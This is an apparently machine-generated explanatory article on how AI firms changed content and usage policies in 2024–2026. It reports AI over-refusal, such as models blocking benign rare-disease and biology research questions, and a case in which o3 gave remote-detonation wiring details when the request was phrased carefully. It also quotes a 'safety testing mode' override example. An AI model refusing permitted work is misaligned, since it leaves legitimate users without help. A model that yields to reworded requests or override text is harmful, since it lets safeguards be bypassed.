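# The loosening of AI content and usage policies, 2024–2026

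## How AI companies limit content and use, and what changed

AI companies use published policies, training, filters and account bans to limit what their chatbots and image generators produce and what customers may do with them. The limits cover subjects such as sexual images, weapons, medical advice, election campaigning and surveillance. Between 2024 and 2026, several companies relaxed some of these limits. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told its models to engage more with sensitive topics and let its image generator depict more. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, added a "spicy" setting for sexual images. Meta's internal guidelines let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children until a press report exposed the guidelines in August 2025.

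The same companies also tightened some rules in these years, sometimes within weeks of loosening others. A company can also loosen a written rule without changing the filter that enforces it, or do the reverse, so any judgement about the trend depends on whether a given limit is in the written rules or the filters.

### One request, six layers

An AI company can set limits through its usage policy, a document on model behaviour, the model's training, classifiers around the model, product settings and age gates, or the enforcement of rules against accounts. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague to ChatGPT and asks for a version in which she is naked.

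A usage policy is a company's published set of rules on what customers may do with its models, enforced through warnings, suspensions and bans. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibits using its services for non-consensual intimate content, or using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Both rules depend on consent, which software cannot determine from a photograph. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, prohibits more. It forbids non-consensual intimate imagery and tools for making it, and also all sexually explicit content, including erotic chat, regardless of consent.

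A usage policy binds customers but doesn't control how the model responds. Companies set that out in a behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, public since May 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule applies to a request for help with a bomb, while a user who asks ChatGPT to roast him overrides a default against abuse. The hard rules cover behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, or that breaks the law, so they would cover a naked picture wherever making it is a crime. A company can loosen its restrictions on a topic considerably by moving it from the hard rules to the defaults, since the model then stays cautious only until a user or developer asks it not to be.

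OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, but they do so imperfectly. The company usually writes the Spec to describe how its models should behave up to three months later. It also concedes that models sometimes learn the wrong thing in training and that training never covers every situation. Training can also come before the written guidance. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company trained its GPT-5 Instant model to handle signs of distress on 3 October 2025 and widened the Spec's guidance on mental health on 27 October. Behaviour can also change without a change to the rules. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini update intended to improve the length of answers. The update had been in use for less than a week when OpenAI withdrew it, after its monitoring showed a rise in flagged content.

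In the photograph example, the model's training should lead it to refuse, which means declining all or part of a request on grounds of safety or policy. Over-refusal means refusing a request that is harmless or that the company's own rules allow, such as changing the colleague's haircut in the photograph with her consent. The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of test requests that a model fulfils in full. How to interpret it depends on the test set, since a rate of 95% is good on harmless requests but alarming on requests for nerve agents. Partial answers also make the rate harder to interpret. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced the Spec's old refusal style with "safe completion", in which the model helps as far as it safely can. A model trained that way gives fewer outright refusals, but its compliance rate may hardly change because partial answers don't count as full compliance.

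ChatGPT does not depend on the model's refusal alone. Around it sit classifiers, separate programs that score prompts or outputs and block those they judge to break a rule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers the image generator that the company launched in September 2026, and the checks run in this order:

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before anything reaches the image generator.
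2. A monitoring model examines the uploaded photograph and the text, alone and in combination, because a harmless photograph and a bland instruction can add up to a malicious edit.
3. If the generator does produce a picture, the monitor inspects it before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Most produced a safe image, but users of the main model would have seen an unsafe one in 1.09% of cases. The rate was 0.52% for sexual prompts, 89.1% of which were blocked, and 1.64% for a mixed category that includes compromising depictions of real people. These prompts are much more hostile than ordinary traffic, so the percentages don't estimate how often real users see such images. The overall rate was down from 1.64% for the previous version, but the improvement was not statistically significant. OpenAI has since listed a card for version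 2.6 on its *Deployment safety* page. For video, it runs similar checks on output frames and audio transcripts, according to the *Sora 2* system card.

Which rules apply depends on product settings and the user's age, and sometimes on professional standing. Grok's "spicy" setting allows content that the default setting blocks. OpenAI planned a comparable adult mode for text, which would have let verified adults have erotic conversations, but abandoned it. Age gates also tighten the rules for younger users. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced narrower answers about weapons and security systems for users it classifies as teens, even in chats that seem harmless, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). Anthropic invites customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences to apply for "adjusted safeguards", and OpenAI grants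 selected partners case-by-case exceptions to its usage policy.

OpenAI can also withdraw access from users who break its rules, and they can appeal. Its image system card describes suspending accounts for repeated misuse, but that passage concerns biological threats, and it is unclear how many attempts at a naked picture would lead OpenAI to suspend our user's account. If the colleague were seventeen, the case could go beyond the company, because OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. OpenAI also acts against conduct that is hard to spot one message at a time. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators started from some AI-generated social media posts and found a sham index of national "sovereignty" and a website of misattributed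 academic work. OpenAI banned the accounts behind them.

### Loose in one layer, strict in another

OpenAI's tests of the image generator it released inside GPT-4o in March 2025 show how much the layers can differ in their effects. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports results from thousands of synthetic conversations. With only the blocking of prompts and outputs in place, 3.1% of results were unsafe, and the system refused 10.1% of the requests it should have granted. Adding the chat model's own refusals reduced unsafe results to 2.5% but raised wrongful refusals to 17.0%. On those figures, a company could relax the chat model enough for users to notice at once, while increasing the rate of unsafe images by about half a percentage point. OpenAI moved roughly in that direction. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written by its head of model behaviour in the week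 of the launch, describes a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

By contrast, OpenAI's product is stricter than its policy on sexual content for adults, because the company never released adult mode. Its current usage policy has no general ban on such content and prohibits only sexual violence, non-consensual content and anything involving minors.

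Written policy is still the best-documented layer, and OpenAI's includes a changelog that goes back to February 2021. The early entries show that loosening began before 2024. In 2021, OpenAI told developers that tweet generators were not allowed. Until October 2022, developers needed its approval before launching an application. In November 2022, it stopped requiring them to register and turned to monitoring instead.

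OpenAI now arranges the policy under five headings. The first, "Protect people", covers threats, promotion of self-harm, weapons, malicious cyber activity, real-money gambling, and tailored professional advice without a licensed professional involved. The second covers privacy and forbids social scoring and facial recognition databases made without consent, among other things. The third protects minors. The fourth, "Empower people", covers fraud, academic dishonesty, political campaigning, and the automation of high-stakes actions without human review. The fifth covers customers who use OpenAI's outputs to train rival models.

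OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists the changes made on 20 November: clearer restrictions on training rival models, clearer protections for minors, and approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses and for platforms that pass on direct access to its models. OpenAI dropped prior approval for ordinary developers in 2022, but these two groups need it. The human review rule, which covered high-stakes "decisions" in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), now covers "actions", including transactions and submissions. The new wording fits software agents that pay bills or file forms unattended.

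The changelog gives reliable dates but is a poor guide to whether rules became looser or stricter. Three of its four entries since 2024 describe the change as making something clearer, including the entry for 10 January 2024. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses that day but kept its ban on weapons. A spokesperson told the outlet that OpenAI wanted clarity and the ability to discuss national security projects.

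Anthropic both tightened and loosened its rules. When it renamed its Acceptable Use Policy in 2024, it added requirements for high-risk uses and duties to disclose AI, according to *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*. The new version, archived as *Usage Policy* (2024), took effect on 6 June. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) spelled out prohibitions on cyberattacks, narrowed a blanket ban on campaign and lobbying content, and limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses. The law firm Baker Donelson observed in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that OpenAI's October 2025 rule on professional advice closely resembled Anthropic's revisions of that August. The two companies were therefore converging on restrictions as well as freedoms.

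Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most changes in the latest revision, effective 12 November 2026, as clarifications of existing rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts and found that some rules had loosened and others had tightened. Anthropic removed an explicit ban on personalised vote targeting and took automatically generated media content off its high-risk list. It added a ban on planting fake sources for search engines and AI systems to draw on. It also lowered the threshold for enforcement from learning of a violation to suspecting one, but added warnings and limits on access as milder penalties. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported the election changes as a tightening. Overall, the changes seem too mixed to call the revision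 either a loosening or a tightening.

### Chronology, January 2024 to December 2026

Each label compares a change with what it replaced, whatever the company called it.

| Date | Company | Layer | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Jan 2024 | OpenAI | Usage policy | Drops the "military and warfare" ban and keeps the weapons ban, as The Intercept reported | Loosened |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Behaviour document | Publishes the first Model Spec | New |
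| 6 Jun 2024 | Anthropic | Usage policy | Adds requirements for high-risk uses and disclosure duties | Tightened |
| 29 Jan 2025 | OpenAI | Usage policy | Clarifies prohibitions under applicable laws | No clear direction |
| Feb 2025 | OpenAI | Behaviour document | Revises the Model Spec to favour engagement with sensitive topics | Loosened |
| 25 Mar 2025 | OpenAI | Training and classifiers | Releases GPT-4o image generation with fewer blanket refusals | Loosened |
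| 6 Jun 2025 | OpenAI | Training | Withdraws an o4-mini update after flagged content rises | Tightened |
| Aug 2025 | xAI | Product setting | Adds "spicy" mode to Grok's image and video tool | Loosened |
| Aug 2025 | Meta | Behaviour document (internal) | Deletes passages that allowed romantic chat with children | Tightened |
| 12 Sep 2025 | OpenAI | Behaviour document | Adopts safe completion; adds limits on what agents may do unasked | Mixed |
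| 15 Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Usage policy | Narrows the campaign-content ban; adds cyberattack prohibitions | Mixed |
| 3 Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Training | Trains GPT-5 Instant to de-escalate when users are in distress | Tightened |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Product setting and age gate | Announces adult mode, which it later abandons | Loosening planned, never released |
| 27 Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Behaviour document | Extends self-harm guidance to delusions and mania; discourages emotional reliance | Tightened |
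| 29 Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Usage policy | Merges its rules into one set for all products | No clear direction |
| 18 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | Behaviour document | Adds principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Tightened |
| Jan 2026 | xAI | Product setting and classifiers | Restricts edits that put real people in revealing clothes | Tightened |
| 3 Mar 2026 | OpenAI | Training | Releases GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer "dead ends" and caveats | Loosened |
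| 18 Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Behaviour document | Clarifies how models should relate to teens | No clear direction |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | Classifiers | Launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with added safeguards | Tightened |
| 30 Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Age gate | Announces narrower answers on weapons for teens | Tightened |
| 12 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Usage policy and enforcement | Drops the vote-targeting ban; bans fake source networks; acts on suspicion | Mixed |
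| 20 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Usage policy | Requires approval for access intermediaries; widens human review | Tightened |

Tightenings outnumber loosenings in this table, but the count is a poor measure because the changes differ so much in reach. One revised paragraph in the Model Spec can change the answers every ChatGPT user gets, while a rule for access intermediaries affects only a few firms. The table also over-represents companies that publish their changes. OpenAI and Anthropic publish and date their revisions, whereas Meta's guidelines became public only through a leak. The subjects of the changes are more informative than their number. Many of the tightenings concern minors, people in distress and images of real people. The loosenings mostly concern what adults may discuss or depict, and who may buy the service.

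That pattern fits two explanations. The companies may have corrected models that had been refusing too much and added protections where they found real harm. Or competition may have led them to lower their standards, and they later added restrictions under pressure to fix the resulting problems. Deciding between these explanations requires not only dates but also evidence of whether the models actually became more permissive, who was hurt, and why the companies acted.

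On paper, OpenAI separates its rules on taste and offence from its safeguards against catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or loss of human control, for instance through biological weapons or runaway AI systems. It has a Preparedness Framework for dangerous capabilities, and it applied its biological-risk blocking to ChatGPT Images 2.5 even though the model had not crossed the threshold that would require it. It is less clear whether the separation holds in practice, because the same companies, training methods and commercial pressures shape both.

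## The case that looser rules corrected over-refusal

Defenders of the looser rules argue that companies had drawn their limits around topics, although the harm in an answer depends mostly on who asks and why. A shopkeeper who wants to know how shoplifters work needs much the same information as a shoplifter. A security firm training a filter may want the same phishing emails that a fraudster would send. Both examples come from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the post that accompanied the first version of the Spec. Banning a topic mostly stops honest people, because they far outnumber dishonest askers on most topics.

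The harm from those refusals is easy to overlook. A harmful answer can produce a victim, a news story or a lawsuit, but a user who gets a needless refusal tends to give up or look elsewhere, and nobody records the loss. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) recorded such refusals when it tested four models on questions about diagnosing rare diseases. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none of the questions and ranked the right disease first in 20.9% to 27.7% of cases. Claude Fable 5 blocked nearly all of them, leaving only six responses to score. Anthropic's documentation said blocked queries would pass to Opus 4.8 for an answer, but the paper found no case of this among the 1,945 refusals it logged across all its benchmarks. In 39 of 305 refusals on another medical test, Fable 5 had already written substantial clinical reasoning, which the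 system then withheld.

The argument is also political, because a chatbot that declines to discuss a subject affects everyone who uses it. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warned against avoiding topics in ways that, at scale, "may shut out some viewpoints from public life". Joanne Jang of its model-behaviour team said "We can't create one model with the exact same set of behavior standards" that the whole world will love, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. By March 2026 OpenAI was comparing AI to basic internet infrastructure and arguing that it should limit intellectual freedom only where the broad range of users needs it to.

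Free-expression scholars reach a similar position from human rights law. *That Violates My Policies*, by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, and outside experts, assesses AI companies by the tests that international law applies to governments. Under those tests, a restriction on speech should be clear, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. Companies have no legal duty to meet them, but the scholars argue that vague rules do damage even when a company writes them, because a few firms now control so much of people's access to information.

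### Why models refuse harmless requests

Safety training teaches a model to refuse by example. If most training requests that contain the word "kill" end in a refusal, the model may learn to react to the word and ignore the rest of the sentence. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with 250 harmless questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, that resemble dangerous ones. It also included 200 unsafe questions, because otherwise a model that answered everything would have earned a perfect score. Most of these were small edits of the harmless ones, with killing a Python process changed to killing a person.

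The researchers labelled the answers by hand. Llama 2, running with Meta's standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on questions that placed violence in a safe setting such as a video game, fully refusing 24 out of 25. It often identified the question as being about a game and refused anyway. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. After an early draft of their paper and other criticism, Meta dropped the standing instructions, and full refusals fell to 14%.

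Two other models in the test rarely refused harmless questions but handled unsafe ones very differently. Mistral's 7B model fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless questions, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless questions and all but one of the unsafe ones. Its mistaken refusals clustered in questions about private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. It refused 52% of these.

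Over-refusal can happen even when a model interprets a request correctly, because it can't determine what the user will do with the answer. It therefore has to treat some uncertain requests as harmless and others as dangerous. In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a chatbot receives one million requests on sensitive subjects, of which 10,000 (1%) are malicious. The system gives each request a risk score and refuses those above a threshold. A strict threshold catches 95% of the malicious requests but also refuses 10% of the harmless ones. A looser threshold catches 80% of the malicious requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones.

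| Illustrative outcome | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Malicious requests answered | 500 | 2,000 |
| Harmless requests refused | 99,000 | 9,900 |
| Harmless share of all refusals | 91% | 55% |

Under the strict threshold, the system answers 90% of harmless requests, but nine in ten refusals still go to people who meant no harm, because so few requests are malicious. Loosening the threshold lets through 89,100 more harmless requests and 1,500 more malicious ones, or about 59 harmless requests for each malicious one. The change is worthwhile if an extra malicious answer does less harm, on average, than 59 needless refusals. That is probably true for shoplifting methods, which anyone can look up, but an extra answer about a nerve agent would do far more harm than that. If only 0.1% of requests were malicious, the ratio would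 rise to about 600 to one, so the right threshold also depends on the malicious share, which outsiders rarely know.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Improving the scoring itself is better because it can reduce over-refusal without reducing safety. A system that caught 95% of malicious requests while refusing only 1% of harmless ones would let through the same 89,100 harmless requests and no additional malicious ones. A chat model has no single threshold like the one in the example, but training it on more or fewer refusals has a comparable effect.

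### What the tests found

Researchers soon needed harder tests than XSTest, because newer models answered nearly all of its harmless questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test prompts. Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, wrote toxic requests in ten categories and then rewrote each one into several harmless requests that might still trigger a refusal. One example is a request for instructions on making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was harmless. That left 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The benchmark also has 600 toxic prompts to test whether models still refuse harmful requests.

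Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the 80,000 harmless prompts, and an early GPT-3.5 refused 49%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the method searches for prompts that models are likely to refuse. Cui and colleagues note that a random sample of natural prompts yields very few refusals. But across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

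That finding supports the case for correction because it shows that over-refusal was widespread. But later versions of GPT-3.5 became less safe as well as refusing fewer harmless prompts, as would be expected if the model had simply become less likely to refuse any prompt. Cui and colleagues read the general decline in over-refusal among newer models as progress in safety training, but at least for GPT-3.5, part of that decline came at the expense of safety.

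Tests of political speech developed separately. In February 2024 the think tank The Future of Free Speech examined the usage policies of six leading systems and their responses to prompts. It concluded that broad and vague rules often led to undue restrictions. Some chatbots refused to write a Facebook post arguing against the participation of transgender women in women's sports. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) looked back on that work and reported that some models had become more open by April 2025. In the think tank's October 2025 assessment of eight providers, outright refusals were rare. xAI's Grok 4 earned a perfect score on contentious social and political prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen3 came last. The score measures only willingness to discuss such subjects and doesn't cover how Grok handled images of real people.

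The 2024 study relied on a small, hand-picked set of prompts. For the 2025 report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, the Princeton researchers Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro built a larger set by turning news headlines into opinion questions. They asked models to argue both sides of each question, first as direct answers and then as social media posts. No model refused outright. But when Greene and Shapiro asked for posts taking the negative side on 19 issues, both DeepSeek and GPT wrote affirmative ones 22% of the time. When asked for affirmative posts, GPT wrote negative ones 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. GPT-4o judged which side each post took, so some of these apparent switches may be its errors. Even so, a model can stop refusing and still not write what the user asked for, which a count of refusals would not show.

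By 2026 over-refusal had declined in most places but remained severe in a few. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the older tests are close to saturated for recent models. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, however, a classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5 before the model could answer, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for almost three quarters of the needless refusals on that test, and these would remain even if Anthropic made the model more permissive.

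Refusal rates are highest in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on biological research prompts of varying sensitivity. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of them, including 91.7% of the benign ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6%. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. The figure for benign prompts is imprecise because it comes from only 12 prompts, each tried five times. Refusal rates also depend heavily on framing. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the prompts in their basic form and 86.7% under one alternative framing. A low rate is not necessarily a good result, since Mistral's model answered nearly all of the borderline requests as well as the benign ones. Still, refusing 91.7% of benign research questions is hard to defend as caution, and it affects people with an obvious legitimate need.

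### The February 2025 Model Spec

OpenAI made the fullest attempt to write the argument into policy. The May 2024 version of its Model Spec had three broad objectives, six rules and a list of defaults. The rules included "Don't respond with NSFW content" (not safe for work), and the defaults included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI illustrated that default with a user who insists that the Earth is flat. In the ideal response, the model mentions the scientific consensus once and then tells the user that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs.

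The revision of 12 February 2025 replaced that advice with "Seek the truth together". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the model should be willing to explore any topic from any perspective without pushing an agenda, but it should also question assumptions and give critical feedback. The Decoder reported that OpenAI expected its models to take clear stances on matters such as disinformation and to stop flattering users. This part of the revision loosened the limits on what the model would discuss but also made it more ready to disagree, so the flat-Earther gets more pushback than under the old version.

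In the announcement's best-known sentence, OpenAI wrote that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", provided the model isn't causing significant harm to the user or others. OpenAI's usual example is a request for a business plan for a tobacco company. The Spec requires the model to write the plan without first asking the user to justify the venture ethically. Under the October 2025 version, the model should also assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous and "never refuse a request unless required to do so" by the Spec's chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

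The sexual-content rule changed most. In 2024 the ban on NSFW material covered erotica, extreme gore and slurs. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* reported that OpenAI was already considering whether to relax the ban, while ruling out deepfakes. The only sexual content that the 2025 version prohibited outright was content involving minors. It reclassified erotica and gore as sensitive material, which the model may produce in suitable contexts, and let the model translate or summarise sensitive text that users supplied. According to a note in the Spec, which a user quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode". In the same note, OpenAI drew "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. OpenAI later planned such a mode for adults but dropped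 it.

Much stayed banned, including detailed instructions for building a bomb, help violating someone's privacy, reproductions of copyrighted books, encouragement of self-harm, hateful content about protected groups and targeted political manipulation. Even a system message, which outranks developers' instructions, can't lift the ban on sexual content involving minors. In an example from the October 2025 version, a system message tells the model that it is in a "safety testing mode" and must ignore all safety policies, but the model should still refuse a request for a sexual story about a minor.

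OpenAI had only thin evidence at the time that the revision was an improvement. It tested its models on a set of difficult prompts and reported that they followed the Spec significantly better than its best system from the previous May. It attributed most of the gain to better training and some to the policy changes. An older model will naturally do worse against rules written after its release. OpenAI also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, but conceded that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Neither exercise measured whether users or third parties suffered less harm.

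Some critics objected to the Spec's instruction never to refuse unless the rules require it. No list of rules anticipates every harm, so a model that may refuse only on listed grounds could have to help with something its makers never imagined. In its 2026 account, OpenAI replied to this kind of objection by arguing that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would end up judging morality for everyone. It added that written rules give the public something to dispute, while a bare instruction to be "helpful and safe" leaves every decision to the model. This reply is good on opinions and lifestyle choices but weaker on unforeseen dangers, where the Spec relies on an instruction to follow the spirit of the rules as well as the letter.

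The examples also drew criticism because many have obvious answers. OpenAI says it prefers hard prompts near an important boundary, but few people would expect a chatbot to refuse to write a plan for a lawful business. A more useful example would be a request that is most likely to be used harmlessly but could be used to cause serious harm.

Another commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, compared the objectives in the 2024 version to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which a robot obeys people unless doing so would cause harm. Under OpenAI's objectives, the model helps the user provided that, among other things, the answer doesn't reflect poorly on the company. Refusals that protect only the company's image are the easiest to condemn as over-refusal, because they don't prevent harm to anyone. The 2025 version dropped the instruction to make OpenAI look good but kept "maintaining OpenAI's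 license to operate" among the company's goals.

The free-expression scholars thought the changes had not gone far enough. The Future of Free Speech credited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with trying to reduce refusals and engage with a range of viewpoints. But it found that providers' rules on hate speech and disinformation were still generally vague, and that none of the eight companies disclosed its training data or the reinforcement learning process that teaches models what counts as harmful.

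### From hard refusals to safe completions

A more lenient rule still leaves the model with a choice between answering and refusing. OpenAI designed safe completion to avoid that choice, and introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, a month before adding it to the Spec. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) first show how the older method, refusal training, failed. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the electrical details needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It supplied currents, wiring and components when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. Refusal training had taught the model to guess the user's intent from the wording, so it gave dangerous details in response to careful phrasing and could refuse an honest user who phrased a question clumsily.

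Safe completion judges the answer instead of the asker. The model first learns from examples of three responses: a full answer where there is no material risk, a general answer without operational detail where the subject is restricted, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives where even a partial answer would be unsafe. In the next stage of training, one scoring model rates each answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another rates its helpfulness on the same scale. The reward is the product of the two:

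reward = helpfulness × safety

For example, a complete recipe for a weapon might get 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous steps might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, for a reward of 0.54, the highest of the three. Training therefore pushes the model toward the most useful answer that stays within the rules.

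OpenAI changed the rules as well. Its earlier policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse any prompt that sought, or too closely resembled a request for, advice or instructions for committing a crime. Under the new policy, refusal depends on "meaningful facilitation", or whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A question about car thieves' most effective methods now gets a broad overview of well-known techniques, but if the user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even general information. Yuan and colleagues defend the old policy as appropriate for early models such as the original GPT-4 and argue that newer reasoning models can draw finer distinctions. This is perhaps the best version of the case for correction, since it explains why a strict rule that was sensible for crude models would have been a mistake to keep after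 they improved.

The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. In the more controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the type of safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and on malicious prompts the difference was more than one point on a four-point scale. In the comparison of released models, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. That gain can't all be credited to safe completion, because the two models differ in many other ways.

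The helpfulness scale somewhat favours the new style. It gives 1 point for a bare refusal, 2 for a refusal with safety education and 3 for suitable alternatives, so a model can gain a point or two by changing how it refuses, even if the user learns nothing of what they asked. As a partial check, human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers as safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. Results for the smaller pair were similar, with the safe-completion version rated more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version in 30%.

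When the new models gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This matters for the correction argument because it shows a company improving helpfulness without simply moving the threshold for refusal. OpenAI did all of this research itself and used its own models for most of the grading, but the experiment with matched models is the clearest evidence for the view.

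Safe completion sometimes makes a model more restrictive. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's public explanation of the method, gives a fireworks example in which GPT-5 withholds the currents and wiring that o3 had supplied, and instead offers safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and a checklist for vendors. For a licensed pyrotechnician with a faulty display, GPT-5's answer is less useful than o3's. The method makes the level of caution depend less on wording, so people who phrase a request badly get more help than before, while people who phrase it well sometimes get less.

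### Changes that the argument does not cover

A model is over-refusing when it won't say where to buy a can of coke or tell a shopkeeper how thieves work. These refusals are clearly mistakes, whatever one thinks about free expression, and correcting them brings the model closer to a standard the company already had.

Erotica for adults is a different case, because a model that refused to write it in 2024 was following OpenAI's rule. When OpenAI relaxed the ban the following year, it was changing its view of what counts as harmful rather than correcting a malfunction. The change may well be right, but OpenAI justified it by adults' freedom to decide for themselves, which is a value judgement that scores on XSTest or OR-Bench can't confirm. Support from users and developers for a grown-up mode shows that there is demand for it, but doesn't show that it is harmless. The "meaningful facilitation"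 policy falls somewhere in between, since OpenAI changed its rule but also measured the effect on unsafe answers.

The argument from context is also weaker when the person at risk is not the person typing. A user who asks about drugs or extreme politics mostly bears the consequences of the answer, but a woman whose colleague uploads her photograph bears the consequences of a request she didn't make. Assuming that the colleague has good intentions may do her serious harm, at no risk to the colleague. The defence of frank conversation therefore doesn't automatically justify looser rules for images of real people.

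Some of the changes have nothing to do with refusals. When OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, it changed who could buy its services and for what. Whether that was wise depends on one's view of the customers. Anthropic's narrowing of its blanket ban on campaign content is closer to a correction of over-refusal, because a blanket ban also blocks harmless users, but the company was still changing a rule rather than fixing a model that had misapplied one.

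The loosening also did not closely match the measured over-refusal. The worst over-refusal recorded in 2026 is in biology and medicine, where Anthropic's models turn away researchers and diagnosticians. The most visible loosening concerned political argument, sexual content and images. A defender can explain this with the threshold example. Even thousands of needless refusals may be justified if missing one dangerous request could contribute to an epidemic, but they would be absurd if the only risk were a rude joke. That explains why companies keep strict filters on dangerous biology, but not why a filter should block the diagnosis of rare diseases, which has little to do with weapons. The remedy there would be a more accurate filter, and companies may find it easier to relax a rule about taste than to build such a filter.

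If looser rules corrected over-refusal, wrongful refusals should have fallen with no rise in unsafe answers. The matched safe-completion models come close to this pattern, but two other cases don't fit it. Later versions of GPT-3.5 became less safe as they refused less, and removing the chat model's refusals from the GPT-4o image generator would have spared many legitimate users but allowed slightly more unsafe pictures. For most of the other changes, the companies have not published both error rates from before and after. A fall in refusals alone could also reflect a company's wish to please customers, who can take a needlessly refused question to a rival.

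## The case that competition lowered standards

Critics of the looser rules think competition for users explains much of what changed between 2024 and 2026. They say companies relaxed limits on sexual content, companionship and pictures of real people because they feared losing users to less cautious rivals, and would have kept stricter rules if they had trusted each other to do the same.

In a race to the bottom, each rival lowers a standard because the others have, or may, and all end up with lower standards than they would have chosen together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies this idea to safety spending. When one company cuts back, the others come under pressure to match it, and all of them invest less than they would like while their relative positions stay much the same. In its Charter, OpenAI expresses concern that development of the most advanced AI could become "a competitive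 race without time for adequate safety precautions", a passage quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities also lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Why each company would loosen

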